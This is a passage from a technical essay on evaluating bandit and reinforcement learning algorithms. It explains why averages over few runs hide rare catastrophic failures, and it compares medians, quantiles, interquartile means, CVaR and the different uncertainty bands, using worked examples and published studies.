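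The algorithms of Bubeck and colleagues require ε and a bound on the moment as inputs. *Parameter-Free Heavy-Tailed Bandits* (2026) settles what happens without them, a question Genalti and Metelli posed in 2025. Without the moment bound, an algorithm has a sharp trade-off between its regret on fixed problems and its regret on the worst problem. If ε is also unknown, an algorithm's regret can still grow more slowly than T for each fixed ε, but no algorithm can guarantee this uniformly over all ε.

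Rewards and regret can both be heavy-tailed, and Panda and Agrawal bound the regret tail for rewards with only a bounded moment. Simchi-Levi and colleagues assume light-tailed rewards, so an arm's mean is easy to estimate and any heavy tail in the regret comes from the algorithm's choices. A benchmark can separate the two effects by reporting pseudo-regret, because in realised regret a single payout of 25 could mask the loss from 200 rounds on the wrong arm.

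## Why an average over few runs misleads

One criticism of averages is that expected regret is the wrong thing to measure when a few runs are far worse than the rest. This is easy to confuse with the criticism that an average over a few runs is a poor estimate of expected regret.

Whether the mean is the right summary depends on what the benchmark is for. A company that will run an algorithm 10,000 times and pay for all the regret should care about the true mean, because its total loss will be close to 10,000 times that number. But an average over few runs can mislead whatever the purpose. If failed runs are rare, a small sample usually contains none, and its average describes only the ordinary runs.

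### Two invented algorithms

Suppose algorithm A has a regret of 40 in 98% of runs and 2,000 in the other 2%, while algorithm B always has a regret of 60. A's expected regret is 0.98 × 40 + 0.02 × 2,000 = 79.2, so B is better on average.

If k of N runs of A fail, its average regret is 40 + 1,960k/N. With ten runs, there is an 82% chance that none fails and the average is 40. One failure raises the average to 236, and two raise it to 432, so a ten-run average is never close to A's expected regret of 79.2.

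A's sample mean is still unbiased, since it averages exactly 79.2 over all possible ten-run experiments. A's true mean regret is 1.32 times B's. But A's sample mean is a third lower than B's in 82% of those experiments, and about four times B's or more in the other 18%.

A has the lower average whenever k is below N/98:

| Runs, N | Most failures A can have and still beat B | Chance of no failure | Chance that A beats B |
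|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 82% | 82% |
| 50 | 0 | 36% | 36% |
| 98 | 0 | 14% | 14% |
| 99 | 1 | 14% | 41% |
| 100 | 1 | 13% | 40% |
| 200 | 2 | 2% | 24% |
| 1,000 | 10 | under 0.001% | 1% |

Up to 98 runs, a single failure stops A from winning, so A's chance of winning falls with each extra run. At exactly 98 runs, one failure brings A's average to 60, a tie. At 99 runs, one failure brings it to 59.8, so A can win despite one failure, and its chance of winning jumps from 14% to 41%. This is why A is more likely to win with 100 runs than with 50. The chance then falls to 10% at 196 runs and jumps to 24% once A can win despite two failures.

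At 100 runs, A comes out ahead 40% of the time, but most of those leads are near ties, with an average regret of 59.6 against 60. The chance of a clear lead, 40 against 60, falls steadily from 36% at 50 runs to 13% at 100. A results table that bolds the lowest number would show both kinds of lead the same way.

The sample standard deviation does not reveal the problem. The true standard deviation of A's regret is 1,960 × √(0.02 × 0.98), or about 274, but the sample standard deviation of ten runs is zero if none fail and 620 if one does. The experiments that underestimate A's average regret because they contain no failures therefore also make A look perfectly reliable. The standard error, which is the standard deviation divided by √N and measures how far an average typically strays from the true mean, is also zero in those experiments. Its true value at ten runs is 87. Reducing it to half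 the true difference between A and B would take more than 800 runs.

In a skewed distribution like A's, an average over few runs tends to land near the median, which is 40 here, instead of the mean. Real algorithms can show a similar gap between median and mean. Gupta, Sethi and Agrawal (2026), in *Reliable Scale-Free Bandits via Empirical Likelihood*, ran each of their algorithms 1,024 times for 10,000 rounds on six problems. R-UCB, an existing method, had the lowest median regret on four of them but a much larger mean than its competitors, so an average over five runs could easily have ranked it first. Its exploration bonus does not adapt to the scale of the rewards. On one problem, the rewards have a standard deviation of 10, while the bonus for an arm pulled once is at most about 5 even at the end of the run, so R-UCB probably behaves much like the greedy algorithm there.

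Averaging over five runs is not unusual. *Efficient Linear Bandits via Cluster-Aware Sketching* (2026) averages all its results over five independent runs. If one of its algorithms failed in 2% of runs, those five would include no failures 90% of the time. By contrast, *Uncertainty-Aware Selection of Online Algorithms with Simulator Ensembles* (2026) pools 32,000 runs for each setting of an algorithm on each of 1,960 two-armed problems. With that many runs, the standard error of A's average would be about 1.5.

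### Garivier and Cappé's simulations

Garivier and Cappé came across the problem when they simulated the arms with means of 0.9 and 0.8. They compared KL-UCB with UCB, MOSS, UCB-Tuned, UCB-V and DMED, running each algorithm 50,000 times. UCB-V is related to UCB-Tuned but has an extra correction term in its bonus, and DMED plays arms from a list of those that could still be the best. One plot shows the average number of pulls of the worse arm over time, and another uses box plots to show how that number varied between runs at round 5,000.

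UCB-Tuned's average regret was only slightly worse than KL-UCB's, but the box plots showed that its regret varied widely between runs. The authors called it "a very risky algorithm" and doubted that the tail of its regret distribution stays under control as the horizon grows.

They also found that results from 1,000 runs or fewer were unreliable. Small samples typically made the risky algorithms, especially UCB-Tuned, look significantly better than they were. UCB-Tuned's average over 50,000 runs was close to KL-UCB's, so a small error in its favour could have reversed their ranking.

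The unbroken-zeros calculation used earlier for KL-UCB suggests why UCB-Tuned is riskier. On these arms, UCB-Tuned's cautious variance estimate stays above the cap of 1/4 until an arm has had several hundred pulls. Until then, its bonus is √(ln t / 4n), compared with √(ln t / 2n) for the UCB version in these simulations. If the best arm pays 0 on its first n pulls, UCB-Tuned tries it again at about round 13ⁿ, KL-UCB at about 5ⁿ and UCB at about 3.6ⁿ. After three zeros, that is round 2,200 for UCB-Tuned, 125 for KL-UCB and 46 for UCB.

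With waits of 13ⁿ rounds, the tail falls off as about x^−0.9, slightly more slowly than 1/x, so the expected regret would eventually grow as a small power of the horizon. This rough calculation ignores the worse arm's own bonus, but it agrees with the doubt expressed in the paper.

Their second problem resembles online advertising, where rewards are rare. The best of ten arms has a mean of 0.1, and the other nine form three groups of three, with means of 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01. They again used 50,000 runs and plotted the mean regret, the central 99% of runs and the worst 0.05%, which is 25 runs. A benchmark with 1,000 runs would have a 61% chance of containing no run that bad.

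KL-UCB and DMED matched the theoretical lower limit on this problem, and UCB-Tuned's advantage over UCB was much smaller than before. Two variants, KL-UCB+ and DMED+, replace ln t in the exploration term with ln(t/n), so they explore an arm less as its number of pulls, n, grows. Both had significantly lower mean regret, but they "might indeed be too risky" because their regret may occasionally be very far from the mean. Even 50,000 runs gave only hints of this. On a third problem, with truncated exponential rewards, UCB-Tuned was among the best algorithms, so its risk on the first problem does not make it a bad choice everywhere.

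### Should the number of runs match the horizon?

Garivier and Cappé warned that results are likely to be unreliable when the number of runs, N, is much smaller than the horizon, T. They reasoned that the probability of a run with regret proportional to T typically falls only slightly faster than 1/T, so a sample much smaller than T will probably miss such runs. They therefore kept the horizon at 20,000 rounds, below their 50,000 runs.

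Fan and Glynn's later theory agrees well with this advice for an optimized algorithm with normal rewards. The regret of such an algorithm has a 1/x tail, so at T = 20,000, leaving out constants, about 1 run in 20,000 has regret proportional to the horizon. A sample of 1,000 runs has a 5% chance of containing at least one such run, and a sample of 20,000 has a 63% chance.

Under a 1/x tail, the standard error hardly shrinks as runs are added until the number of runs N is close to the horizon T, which limits the largest regret. Below that point, the largest regret among N runs is typically about N, so it alone adds about N²/N = N to the average squared distance from the mean. The sample standard deviation therefore grows roughly as √N, and dividing it by √N to get the standard error roughly cancels that growth. In practice, the spread of the ordinary runs can hide this effect when N is small.

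For KL-UCB on the arms with means of 0.9 and 0.8, the advice calls for more runs than are needed to estimate the mean. The tail exponent is −1.43, so only about 1 run in 1.4 million would spend most of 20,000 rounds on the worse arm. Even 50,000 runs would almost certainly include no such run, but these runs add only about 0.01 to the average number of pulls of the worse arm. UCB-Tuned's exponent is −0.9, so about 1 run in 7,000 would spend most rounds on the worse arm. A sample of 1,000 runs would miss these runs 87% of the time, although they add about 3 pulls to the average, and more at longer horizons. These estimates omit constants that could change them considerably, but the difference between the two algorithms should remain.

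The horizon matters much less when the failure probability does not depend on it. The greedy algorithm ends up on the worse of these arms in more than 11% of runs at any horizon, so a benchmark with 100 runs would contain about 11 failures. For algorithm A, the number of runs needed depends on the 2% failure rate and on how much regret a failure adds compared with the difference between A and B.

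Matching the number of runs N to the horizon T is also impractical for long horizons, because the total number of rounds grows as T². *Regret Analysis of Retry-Based Bandits* (2026) follows 100 runs of 100 million rounds each on a problem with 16 normal arms. Matching N to that horizon would take 10¹⁶ rounds per algorithm. Under a 1/x tail, the chance that any of the 100 runs has regret proportional to the horizon is about one in a million, so the paper's curves almost certainly show only ordinary runs. For Thompson sampling and KL-UCB, two of the algorithms compared, ordinary runs account for nearly all of the mean regret at such a horizon. The paper's own method, with its setting M at 3, had the lowest average regret at 20,000 rounds, but its regret later grew faster than Thompson sampling's. A hundred runs cannot show whether rare failures would make that growth even steeper.

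### Missed failures in deep reinforcement learning

This also happens outside bandits. Patterson and colleagues trained DQN, a reinforcement learning algorithm that uses a neural network to estimate the value of each action, on a small navigation task called PuddleWorld. Most trained agents did well, but about 5% did very badly. The probability that ten runs include none of these bad agents is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

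In one example, all ten runs of DQN were good, so their average overstated its performance and their spread understated its variability. Four kinds of confidence interval computed from those runs missed the true mean, estimated from 250 runs. Another kind contained the mean but was so wide that it covered most of the possible range. That method needed as many as 1,000 runs to detect a difference between DQN and an alternative.

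They concluded that about 20 runs were enough to reflect the variation in this example and 30 to estimate the mean accurately. This seems optimistic because, with a 5% failure rate, 20 runs contain no failures 36% of the time, and 30 runs contain none 21% of the time. It takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. The reference value is also uncertain, since 250 runs would contain 12 or 13 failures on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.4.

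DQN had rare, catastrophic failures in nearly every environment tested, so PuddleWorld was not an unlucky choice. Rare runs can also be unusually good. On Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to get up a hill, 1,000 DQN agents had an average return of about −425. The most common result was about −450, while some agents reached about −250. If every agent had scored one of those two values, one in eight would have scored −250, and a sample of ten runs would have included none of these better agents 26% of the time. In those cases, the sample average would make DQN look worse than it is.

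### When 32 runs are enough

For many algorithms, regret has no long tail at the horizon tested, and a small sample of runs works well. Han (2026), in *Regret without Optimal-Arm Feedback under Reward-Dependent Delays*, studied bandits whose rewards arrive late or never. One setting has 64 arms. The best arm has a mean of 0.75 and its rewards arrive immediately, while the other 63 have a mean of 0.5 and their rewards arrive 2,048 rounds late. Han ran the Balanced Historical Optimism (BHO) algorithm on this setting for 262,144 rounds, first with 32 seeds and later with 256 new ones.

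| | 32 seeds | 256 new seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Average regret | 19,672 | 19,822 |
| Standard error | 57 | 18 |
| Implied standard deviation of one run | 322 | 295 |

The averages differ by 150, or 0.76%. That difference is 2.5 times its standard error, and a gap that large would occur by chance only about 1 time in 80. Han therefore treats the 256-seed average as the more accurate one. The difference hardly matters for ranking algorithms, because a competing method had a regret of 32,260 in the same setting.

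The standard deviation of a BHO run's regret is about 1.5% of its mean, compared with about 350% for algorithm A. Much of this difference comes from how BHO chooses arms. Among the arms whose scores are close enough to the leader's, it pulls the one with the fewest pulls so far. Its bonus has the same form as in Garivier and Cappé's UCB, √(ln t / 2n), but with about 43 in place of ln t, which is only 12.5 at the end of the run. Even if the best arm returned only zeros, BHO would keep considering it for more than 80 pulls, and an arm with a mean of 0.75 almost never returns 80 zeros in a row. This requires a lot of exploration, and BHO's regret is about 30% of what choosing arms at random would give.

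### What the data can show

A researcher can compare the largest regret in a finished set of runs with the median. This is the simplest way to look for signs that the average depends on a few runs. A failed run of A has 50 times the median regret.

It also helps to recompute the average without the worst run. Suppose A fails twice in 100 runs, so its average is 79.2. The two failures account for half of the total regret. Leaving out one of them lowers the average to 59.8, which reverses the ranking against B. This is only a diagnostic, and the reported mean should still include the failed run because it is a real result.

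With more runs, the researcher can split them into batches and compare their averages. If 1,000 runs of A are divided into 20 batches of 50, about seven batches will average 40, another seven will average 79.2, and the rest will average 118.4 or more. Batches of 32 from Han's 256 seeds would typically differ from the overall average by about 0.3%. It also helps to track the sample standard deviation as runs are added, because it settles when the tail is short and tends to jump when a new extreme run appears. Han's two samples gave 322 and 295, which is reassuring.

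However, these checks need at least one failed run in the sample. Ten runs of A without a failure are identical to ten runs of an algorithm that always has a regret of 40, so no calculation on those ten numbers can tell the two algorithms apart. Resampling the runs does not help, because it can only repeat values already in the sample. The evidence then has to come from outside the sample, such as from the algorithm's design, as with BHO's wide bonus, or from a calculation like the one showing that greedy fails in more than 11% of runs.

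Even a sample that contains a failure gives little information about how often failures occur. If A fails once in 50 runs, its true failure rate could easily be 1% or 4%, since the probability of exactly one failure is 31% at a 1% rate and 27% at a 4% rate. A's expected regret is 59.6 at the lower rate, slightly less than B's, but 118.4 at the higher rate, about twice B's.

The sample also gives little information about longer runs. Patterson and colleagues tested the reinforcement learning algorithm EQRC on Mountain Car, cutting off each attempt after 200, 500 or 10,000 steps. The shorter limits capped the damage from the worst attempts, so the average looked better and the variation smaller. A bandit's horizon caps the regret from failed runs in the same way, as in the greedy example. If A's failed runs never recovered, they would add ten times as much to its expected regret at ten times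 the horizon.

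## What the median, quantiles and trimmed averages show and hide

Because a few extreme runs can make an average unreliable, many researchers report a statistic that depends less on them, such as the median. This changes what the benchmark measures. The median describes a typical run, an upper quantile describes a bad run, and the mean gives the average cost over many deployments. These can disagree about which algorithm is better. Algorithm A, from the earlier example, has a regret of 40 in 98% of runs and 2,000 in the rest, while B always has 60, so every statistic for B equals 60:

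| Statistic | True value for A | Better algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 40 | A |
| Interquartile mean | 40 | A |
| 95th percentile | 40 | A |
| Mean | 79.2 | B |
| 99th percentile | 2,000 | B |
| Average of the worst 5% of runs | 824 | B |

### The argument for the mean

The usual argument for the mean is that regret adds up. It assumes that each unit of regret is equally bad, no matter how much came before it, and that the user deploys the algorithm many times, independently, and cares about the total. The total is then close to the number of deployments times the expected regret, so the algorithm with the lowest mean has the lowest total. Over 10,000 deployments, A's total regret would be about 792,000, give or take 27,000, and B's would be 600,000.

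The argument from many deployments does not justify choosing by the mean for a user who deploys once. A's regret is 20 lower than B's with a probability of 98% and 1,940 higher with a probability of 2%. The user can still choose by the mean, but doing so treats a 2% chance of 1,940 extra regret as equivalent to 38.8 extra regret for certain, which is a preference about risk.

The advantage shifts gradually from A to B as the number of deployments grows from one to 10,000. A's chance of having lower total regret than B over n deployments is the same as its chance of having the lower average in a benchmark of n runs, so it falls from 82% at 10 deployments to 1% at 1,000. From 35 deployments onwards, B is more likely to have the lower total. Deployments are easy to overcount. A website that runs one bandit algorithm on a million visitors has a million rounds but only one run, so it gets a single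 draw from the regret distribution.

Other users cannot absorb a large loss, so each extra unit of regret does not always harm them equally. Suppose A's failed runs had a regret of 1,000 instead of 2,000. Its mean would be 59.2, slightly better than B's, but a company that goes bankrupt at 1,000 would, by choosing A, accept a 2% chance of bankruptcy to reduce its mean regret by 0.8. Panda and Agrawal call expected regret a "coarse summary" and give the example of clinical trials, where a run with very large regret may give many patients the worse treatment. A health agency that oversees thousands of trials could fairly defend the mean, because the number of patients given the worse treatment adds up across trials too. That defence is less convincing to the people running a single trial.

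In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a similar conflict in language models they trained on bandit tasks. The trained models had average regret comparable to UCB and Thompson sampling, but they were more likely than the untrained models to abandon exploration early and fail. The paper concludes that the choice of model depends on whether average or worst-case performance matters more for the application.

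The argument for the mean still holds when there are few runs, but the sample mean is then a poor estimate. *Reaction Times and other Skewed Distributions* (Rousselet and Wilcox, 2020) describes this problem for reaction times, which also have a long upper tail. The sample mean is correct on average over many experiments but too low in most of them, as with ten runs of A. The median is steadier, but it does not measure the total regret over many deployments. If the user needs the mean, the remedy is more runs.

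### What the median leaves out

The median can describe a typical run, which the mean may not do. A's mean regret is 79.2, but no run of A has that regret. Patterson and colleagues make the same point about 50 DQN agents learning Mountain Car, none of which matched the mean performance. They also plotted the learning curve of the agent whose average return over training was the median of the 50, and it fluctuated much more than the average curve.

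A bandit paper can plot the regret curve of one median run or the median regret at each round. The second curve may not match any single run, so the caption should state which is plotted.

The median almost always wrongly ranks A ahead of B, however many runs there are. With one run, there is a 2% chance that A fails and B comes out ahead. With three runs, A's median is 40 unless at least two of them fail, which happens about once in 840 experiments. With ten runs, at least five must fail to change A's median, and the probability of that is less than one in a million. As the number of runs grows, the mean becomes more likely to rank B first, while the median becomes more likely to rank A first.

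The median generally doesn't show how bad failures are if they affect fewer than half of the runs. If a fraction f of runs fail, and every failed run is worse than every ordinary run, the median of all runs is the 0.5/(1 − f) quantile of the ordinary runs. For f = 2% this is the 0.51 quantile, and for f = 30% it is the 0.71 quantile. The median therefore rises a little as failures become more common, but it is the same whether failed runs have a regret of 2,000 or 2 million. An algorithm can therefore have a very good median and a poor mean, as R-UCB did in the simulations of Gupta, Sethi and Agrawal.

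The median also affects how researchers tune algorithms. In its bandit experiments, *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) used median final regret on a set of tuning seeds to choose each method's settings, then evaluated the methods on 100 other seeds over 30,000 rounds. Using separate seeds keeps luck during tuning out of the results, but it doesn't rule out settings that often fail. If a setting fails in 40% of runs, its median regret is the 0.83 quantile of its successful runs, and it could still be chosen if that value is low enough. Tuning by the average favours too little exploration when the runs are few and short, whereas tuning by the median does so with any number of runs, as long as most of them succeed.

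The sample median is also biased when the data are skewed. Rousselet and Wilcox explain this with an argument the psychologist Jeff Miller made in 1988. A sample median is about as likely to land at the 60th percentile of the true distribution as at the 40th. If the distribution has a long upper tail, the 60th percentile is further from the true median than the 40th, so sample medians are too high on average. In their most skewed example, the true median was 509 milliseconds, and the median of four observations was 41 milliseconds too high on average. The bias fell to 18 milliseconds with ten observations and 1 millisecond with 100.

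If a benchmark runs a slow new algorithm 5 times and a fast baseline 100 times, the new algorithm's median regret is biased upwards, which makes it look slightly worse than it is. Miller advised against comparing medians from samples of different sizes. Rousselet and Wilcox disagree, because the bias can be estimated and subtracted with a bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the observed data with replacement. The corrected value is twice the sample median minus the average of the bootstrap medians. This correction works well on average with about ten or more observations, but it can be far off in a single experiment. In one of their examples, it changed a sample median of 535.6 to 348.6, when the true value was 508.7.

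They also point out that the sample median is unbiased in another sense, since it is equally likely to be too high or too low. For A the bias is negligible, because the median averages 42.3 even with three runs. A far larger problem is that the median hides failures.

### Upper quantiles and their cost

An upper quantile shows how bad the failed runs are only if failures are common enough to reach it. A's 95th percentile is 40 because only 2% of its runs fail, while its 99th percentile is 2,000. A benchmark that reports the median and the 95th percentile would therefore rank A first on both. A good 95th percentile is still much more informative than a good median, because it implies that failures are unlikely to affect much more than 5% of runs, rather than 50%.

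High quantiles require many runs. The probability that N runs include at least one beyond the true q quantile is 1 − q^N, so the number of runs needed for a 95% chance is:

| Quantile | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| 90th percentile | 29 |
| 95th percentile | 59 |
| 99th percentile | 299 |
| 99.9th percentile | 2,995 |
| 99.95th percentile | 5,990 |

These numbers are only enough to see one such run. Estimating the quantile takes more runs, because the estimate depends on the few runs near it. A rough guide to the precision is the number of runs expected beyond the quantile, because the actual number varies between experiments by about the square root of the expected number. For example, Garivier and Cappé's band for the worst 0.05% of runs is based on 25 runs. The number beyond the true quantile would typically vary by about 5, so perhaps 0.04% to 0.06% of all possible runs have a regret above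 the edge of the band. With a 1/x tail, the regret at that edge is uncertain by about 20%. The same precision would take about 2,500 runs for the 99th percentile and 500 for the 95th.

In the example of A and B, estimating the 99th percentile takes at least as many runs as estimating the mean. With 200 runs, A's estimated 99th percentile is 2,000 if at least three runs fail, which happens 76% of the time. B also has the lower average 76% of the time at 200 runs. With 299 runs, the chance of at least three failures rises to 94%.

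The formula for the quantile can matter too. Suppose one of 100 runs of A fails. Taking the 99th smallest value gives a 99th percentile of 40. NumPy's default method interpolates between the 99th and 100th values and gives 59.6. Another common interpolation rule gives 1,980. All three are legitimate estimates, and they differ this much because 100 runs are too few to estimate a 99th percentile well. A paper that reports a 99th percentile from 100 runs should at least state its rule.

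Quantiles are easier to interpret than the mean if a benchmark stops long runs early. *Sharp Non-Asymptotic Analysis of the Penalized Challenger in β-EB-TCI for Bernoulli Bandits* (2026) studies best-arm identification, in which the algorithm stops once it is confident which arm is best. The paper reports the mean, median, and 10th, 90th and 95th percentiles of the stopping time, along with the share of runs that reached a cap of 700,000 rounds. Without the penalty that the paper analyses, 12.8% of runs reached the cap and were counted as 700,000 rounds in the mean and the quantiles.

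Across those runs, the 90th and 95th percentiles are both exactly 700,000, and the true values are at least that high. The median is still correct because the capped runs would be above it even without the cap. The mean is too low by an unknown amount, even though the capped runs add about 90,000 rounds to it. Unless the share of capped runs is reported, a reader could mistake 700,000 for a real stopping time.

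With few runs, it may be better to show them all. *Optimal Recovery Meets Bayesian Learning* (2026), which compares methods for finding a function's optimum, plots the final regret of every seed without clipping extreme values and marks the median with a black bar. In a plot like this for ten runs of A, a failure would appear as a dot far above the bar, even though it would not change the median.

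### The dispute over the interquartile mean

The interquartile mean drops the top and bottom quarters of the results and averages the rest. It is a compromise between the mean, which uses every result, and the median, which uses only the middle one or two. It is more precise than the median when the data have no extreme values. For normally distributed results, matching the mean's precision takes about 57% more runs with the median and about 20% more with the interquartile mean.

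*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) recommends the interquartile mean for deep reinforcement learning. Researchers in that field usually train each algorithm only 3 to 10 times per task, since five runs on each of more than 50 Atari games can take over 1,000 days on one graphics processor. Benchmarks scale each game's score so that 0 is random play and 1 is an average human, then combine the games into one number. A few games can dominate the mean. For example, two of the algorithms compared in the paper scored above 50 on James Bond. The median would stay the same even if an algorithm scored zero on nearly half of the games. The interquartile mean would fall sharply in that case, but it ignores the size of the James Bond score.

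Agarwal and colleagues also measured how many runs each statistic needs to detect an improvement. They ran five algorithms 100 times on a benchmark of 26 Atari games and drew smaller sets of runs from the results. They then compared one algorithm, SPR, with a copy of itself whose scores were raised by a fixed percentage. The median needed 25 runs to detect a 25% improvement reliably, and 100 runs to detect a 10% improvement. The interquartile mean needed far fewer runs. The median was also biased. SPR's expected median with 5 runs differed from its median with 100 runs by 0.03, about a third of SPR's average improvement over a competing algorithm.

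Patterson and colleagues agree that the interquartile mean is sometimes useful, but they ask researchers to consider whether it is what they want to know or whether they chose it because it needs fewer runs. Some of their failed DQN agents flew off into space in Lunar Lander, and others got stuck in a corner of Cliff World in every episode or learned to jump off the cliff immediately. Dropping these agents leaves out the algorithm's most important weakness. Animal researchers often exclude animals that perform badly, but Patterson and colleagues note that animal researchers know of genes that cause poor performance on particular tasks. Reinforcement learning researchers have no comparable reason to exclude a run.

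Patterson and colleagues think the interquartile mean makes the most sense across collections of environments, and they report that its creators told them this was its original purpose. Some Atari games are nearly trivial and others nearly impossible, so extreme scores may be little help in judging which algorithm is better.

The effect of trimming depends on which results it removes. On Atari, the extreme values are often very high scores, which can inflate the average and overstate typical performance. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) uses the interquartile mean for this reason. In a bandit benchmark, the extreme values are usually failed runs with very large regret, so trimming them makes the algorithm look better. Algorithm A's interquartile mean is 40, and with 12 runs, at least four have to fail before any failed run enters that average.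 At A's failure rate, this happens about once in 14,000 experiments.

The interquartile mean can hide rare failures even across environments, because Agarwal and colleagues pool all runs on all tasks before trimming. With 26 games and 10 runs each, it drops the lowest 65 of 260 scores. If 5% of the runs fail, those 13 scores fall in the lowest quarter and push a few other low scores into the average. The statistic drops slightly, but by the same amount whether the failures are mild or catastrophic.

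Clipping scores also hides how bad a failure is. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) plots each method's average return over three training seeds with low scores clipped at −1, so only the unclipped results in the appendix show the full size of a bad failure.

*PEARL* (2026), which compares bandit algorithms on tasks where some preferences change, reports the interquartile mean to reduce "sensitivity to outliers". The methods ranked the same by the ordinary mean. This is a good use of the statistic, because the agreement shows that extreme runs in the sample did not decide the ranking. The paper also treats its narrow confidence intervals as a sign of low variance between seeds. They are weaker evidence of that, because the interquartile mean leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the runs.

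### Averaging only the worst runs

The conditional value at risk (CVaR) of regret at level α, also called expected shortfall, is the average regret over the worst fraction α of runs. Unlike a quantile, it depends on how bad the failures are, and for small α it averages them with far fewer ordinary runs than the mean does. For A, it is 40 + 39.2/α for any α of at least 2%, which gives 824 for the worst 5% of runs, 432 for the worst 10%, and the ordinary mean of 79.2 at α = 100%. B has a lower CVaR at every level.

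CVaR comes from finance. In *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019) proposed reporting it across training runs. They measured the typical spread between runs with the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, and added CVaR because that range leaves out the tails. They tested five algorithms on continuous-control tasks and four variants of DQN on 60 Atari games, and found that the algorithms with the best median performance were not always the most reliable.

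Their definition averages all results at or beyond a quantile, which can include too many runs when many have exactly the same value. A's 95th percentile is 40, and every run of A has a regret of at least 40, so this definition would give the overall mean of 79.2. Sorting the runs and averaging the worst 5% avoids the problem and gives 824. Exact ties are unlikely in deep reinforcement learning but common in bandit problems, where regret is a sum of a few fixed gaps.

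CVaR makes a single failure much more visible. With 100 runs, one failure of A raises its CVaR, the average of its worst five runs, from 40 to 432. B therefore has the lower CVaR whenever A fails at least once, which happens in 87% of 100-run benchmarks, while B has the lower mean in only 60%. It takes 149 runs for B to have a 95% chance of the lower CVaR.

CVaR still requires enough runs. The worst 5% of ten runs is half a run, so in practice CVaR is just the regret of the worst run, which for A is usually an ordinary one. With a 1/x tail, CVaR can depend mostly on the single largest regret even in a larger sample. Researchers also have to choose the level α before seeing the results, because otherwise they can pick one that suits an algorithm they favour.

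*Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) applies CVaR to repeated evaluations of an agent that has finished training. This measures how badly one trained agent can do on a given attempt, but not how often training produces a bad agent.

*How Risky Is Your Data-Driven Policy?* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of risk for decisions learned from a sample of data. If every deployment draws a new sample and learns again, the CVaR of the observed losses converges to a value that reflects chance in both the sample and the later outcomes. If the learned decision stays fixed and only the outcomes vary, it converges to the risk of that one decision. The first value can be higher even if every learned decision is the best possible by the second measure. A bandit benchmark of independent runs estimates the first kind of risk, which is useful to a company about to deploy the algorithm.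 Once the algorithm has settled on an arm, the company needs to know whether that arm is the right one.

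## Spread between runs and uncertainty about an estimate

A plot of regret over time usually has a shaded band around each curve. In some papers the band shows the spread between runs, and in others it shows the uncertainty about the mean. More runs make the estimate of the spread more accurate without making the spread smaller, but they shrink the uncertainty about the mean towards zero.

A small invented example makes the difference visible. Suppose two arms have a gap of 0.1 and the horizon is 5,000 rounds, so no run can have a regret above 500. Ten runs of an algorithm end with these regrets:

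20, 24, 27, 30, 33, 37, 42, 50, 67, 470

The last run got stuck on the wrong arm. The average is 80, the median is 35, and nine of the ten runs are below the average.

### Several bands from the same ten runs

The sample standard deviation is

s = √( Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)² / (N − 1) )

where xᵢ is the regret of run i and x̄ is the average. Here s is 138. Some software divides by N instead of N − 1 (NumPy does so by default, while pandas uses N − 1), which gives 131. With three runs, the two versions differ by 22%.

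A percentile band runs between two quantiles of the sample, such as the 10th and 90th percentiles. A tolerance interval is a more conservative range that holds at least a chosen share of all possible runs, with a chosen confidence. Patterson and colleagues build one by widening the range between the sample percentiles, because the percentiles of a small sample may be far from the true ones. As the sample grows, the tolerance interval approaches the percentile band.

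The standard error is s/√N, which is 44 here. A Student-t interval for the mean multiplies it by a factor t:

x̄ ± t · s/√N

For 95% confidence, t is 12.7 with two runs, 4.30 with three, 2.78 with five, 2.26 with ten and 1.96 with 1,000. It is large for small samples because s is then a poor estimate of the true standard deviation. Using 1.96 with five runs gives an interval with about 88% confidence, even if the regrets are normally distributed, as the method assumes.

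A bootstrap interval avoids that assumption. The program draws ten values with replacement from the ten regrets, averages them, and repeats this perhaps 10,000 times. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of those averages are the ends of a 95% interval.

| Band | On the ten runs | As runs are added |
|---|---|---|
| Mean ± one standard deviation | −58 to 218 | settles at the true spread |
| 10th to 90th percentile | 24 to 107 | settles at the true percentiles |
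| Tolerance interval for 60% of runs, 95% confidence | 20 to 470 | settles at the true percentiles |
| Mean ± one standard error | 36 to 124 | shrinks to nothing |
| 95% Student-t interval for the mean | −19 to 179 | shrinks to nothing |
| 95% bootstrap interval for the mean | about 30 to 170 | shrinks to nothing |
| 98% interval for the median | 24 to 67 | shrinks to nothing |

The widest of these ranges is more than ten times as wide as the narrowest. The tolerance interval covers only 60% of runs because ten runs are too few to guarantee higher coverage. The last row uses the second-lowest and second-highest runs.

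Patterson and colleagues plotted a confidence interval and a tolerance interval for the same 50 DQN agents on Mountain Car. The confidence interval was narrow, but the tolerance interval was wide. A reader who mistook the confidence interval for the tolerance interval would conclude that DQN agents behave almost identically.

### Bands that fall below zero

Pseudo-regret cannot be negative, yet two of the bands above extend below zero. A symmetric band extends as far below the mean as above it, so one very bad run pushes the lower edge down even though it is no evidence of unusually good runs. The standard-deviation band extends below zero whenever s is larger than the mean.

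The upper edge of the standard-deviation band, at 218, is no better. The failed run had a regret of 470 and no other run was above 67, so the upper half of the band contains no runs.

If every regret is at least zero, a band of one standard error around the mean cannot fall below zero. The sum of the squared regrets is then at most the square of their sum, which implies that the standard error s/√N is at most the mean x̄. A Student-t interval can still cross zero because it multiplies the standard error by a factor t greater than 1. Cutting the band off at zero makes the plot look sensible but leaves the upper edge unchanged. A logarithmic axis cannot show a negative lower edge. A band below zero may also mean that the plot shows realised regret, which can be negative.

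The bootstrap interval cannot fall below the lowest run, because an average of observed values never does. Its upper end, near 170, still depends almost entirely on one run, the 470. About 35% of the resamples leave that run out, and the upper end comes from resamples that include it three times.

### When a 95% interval covers far less

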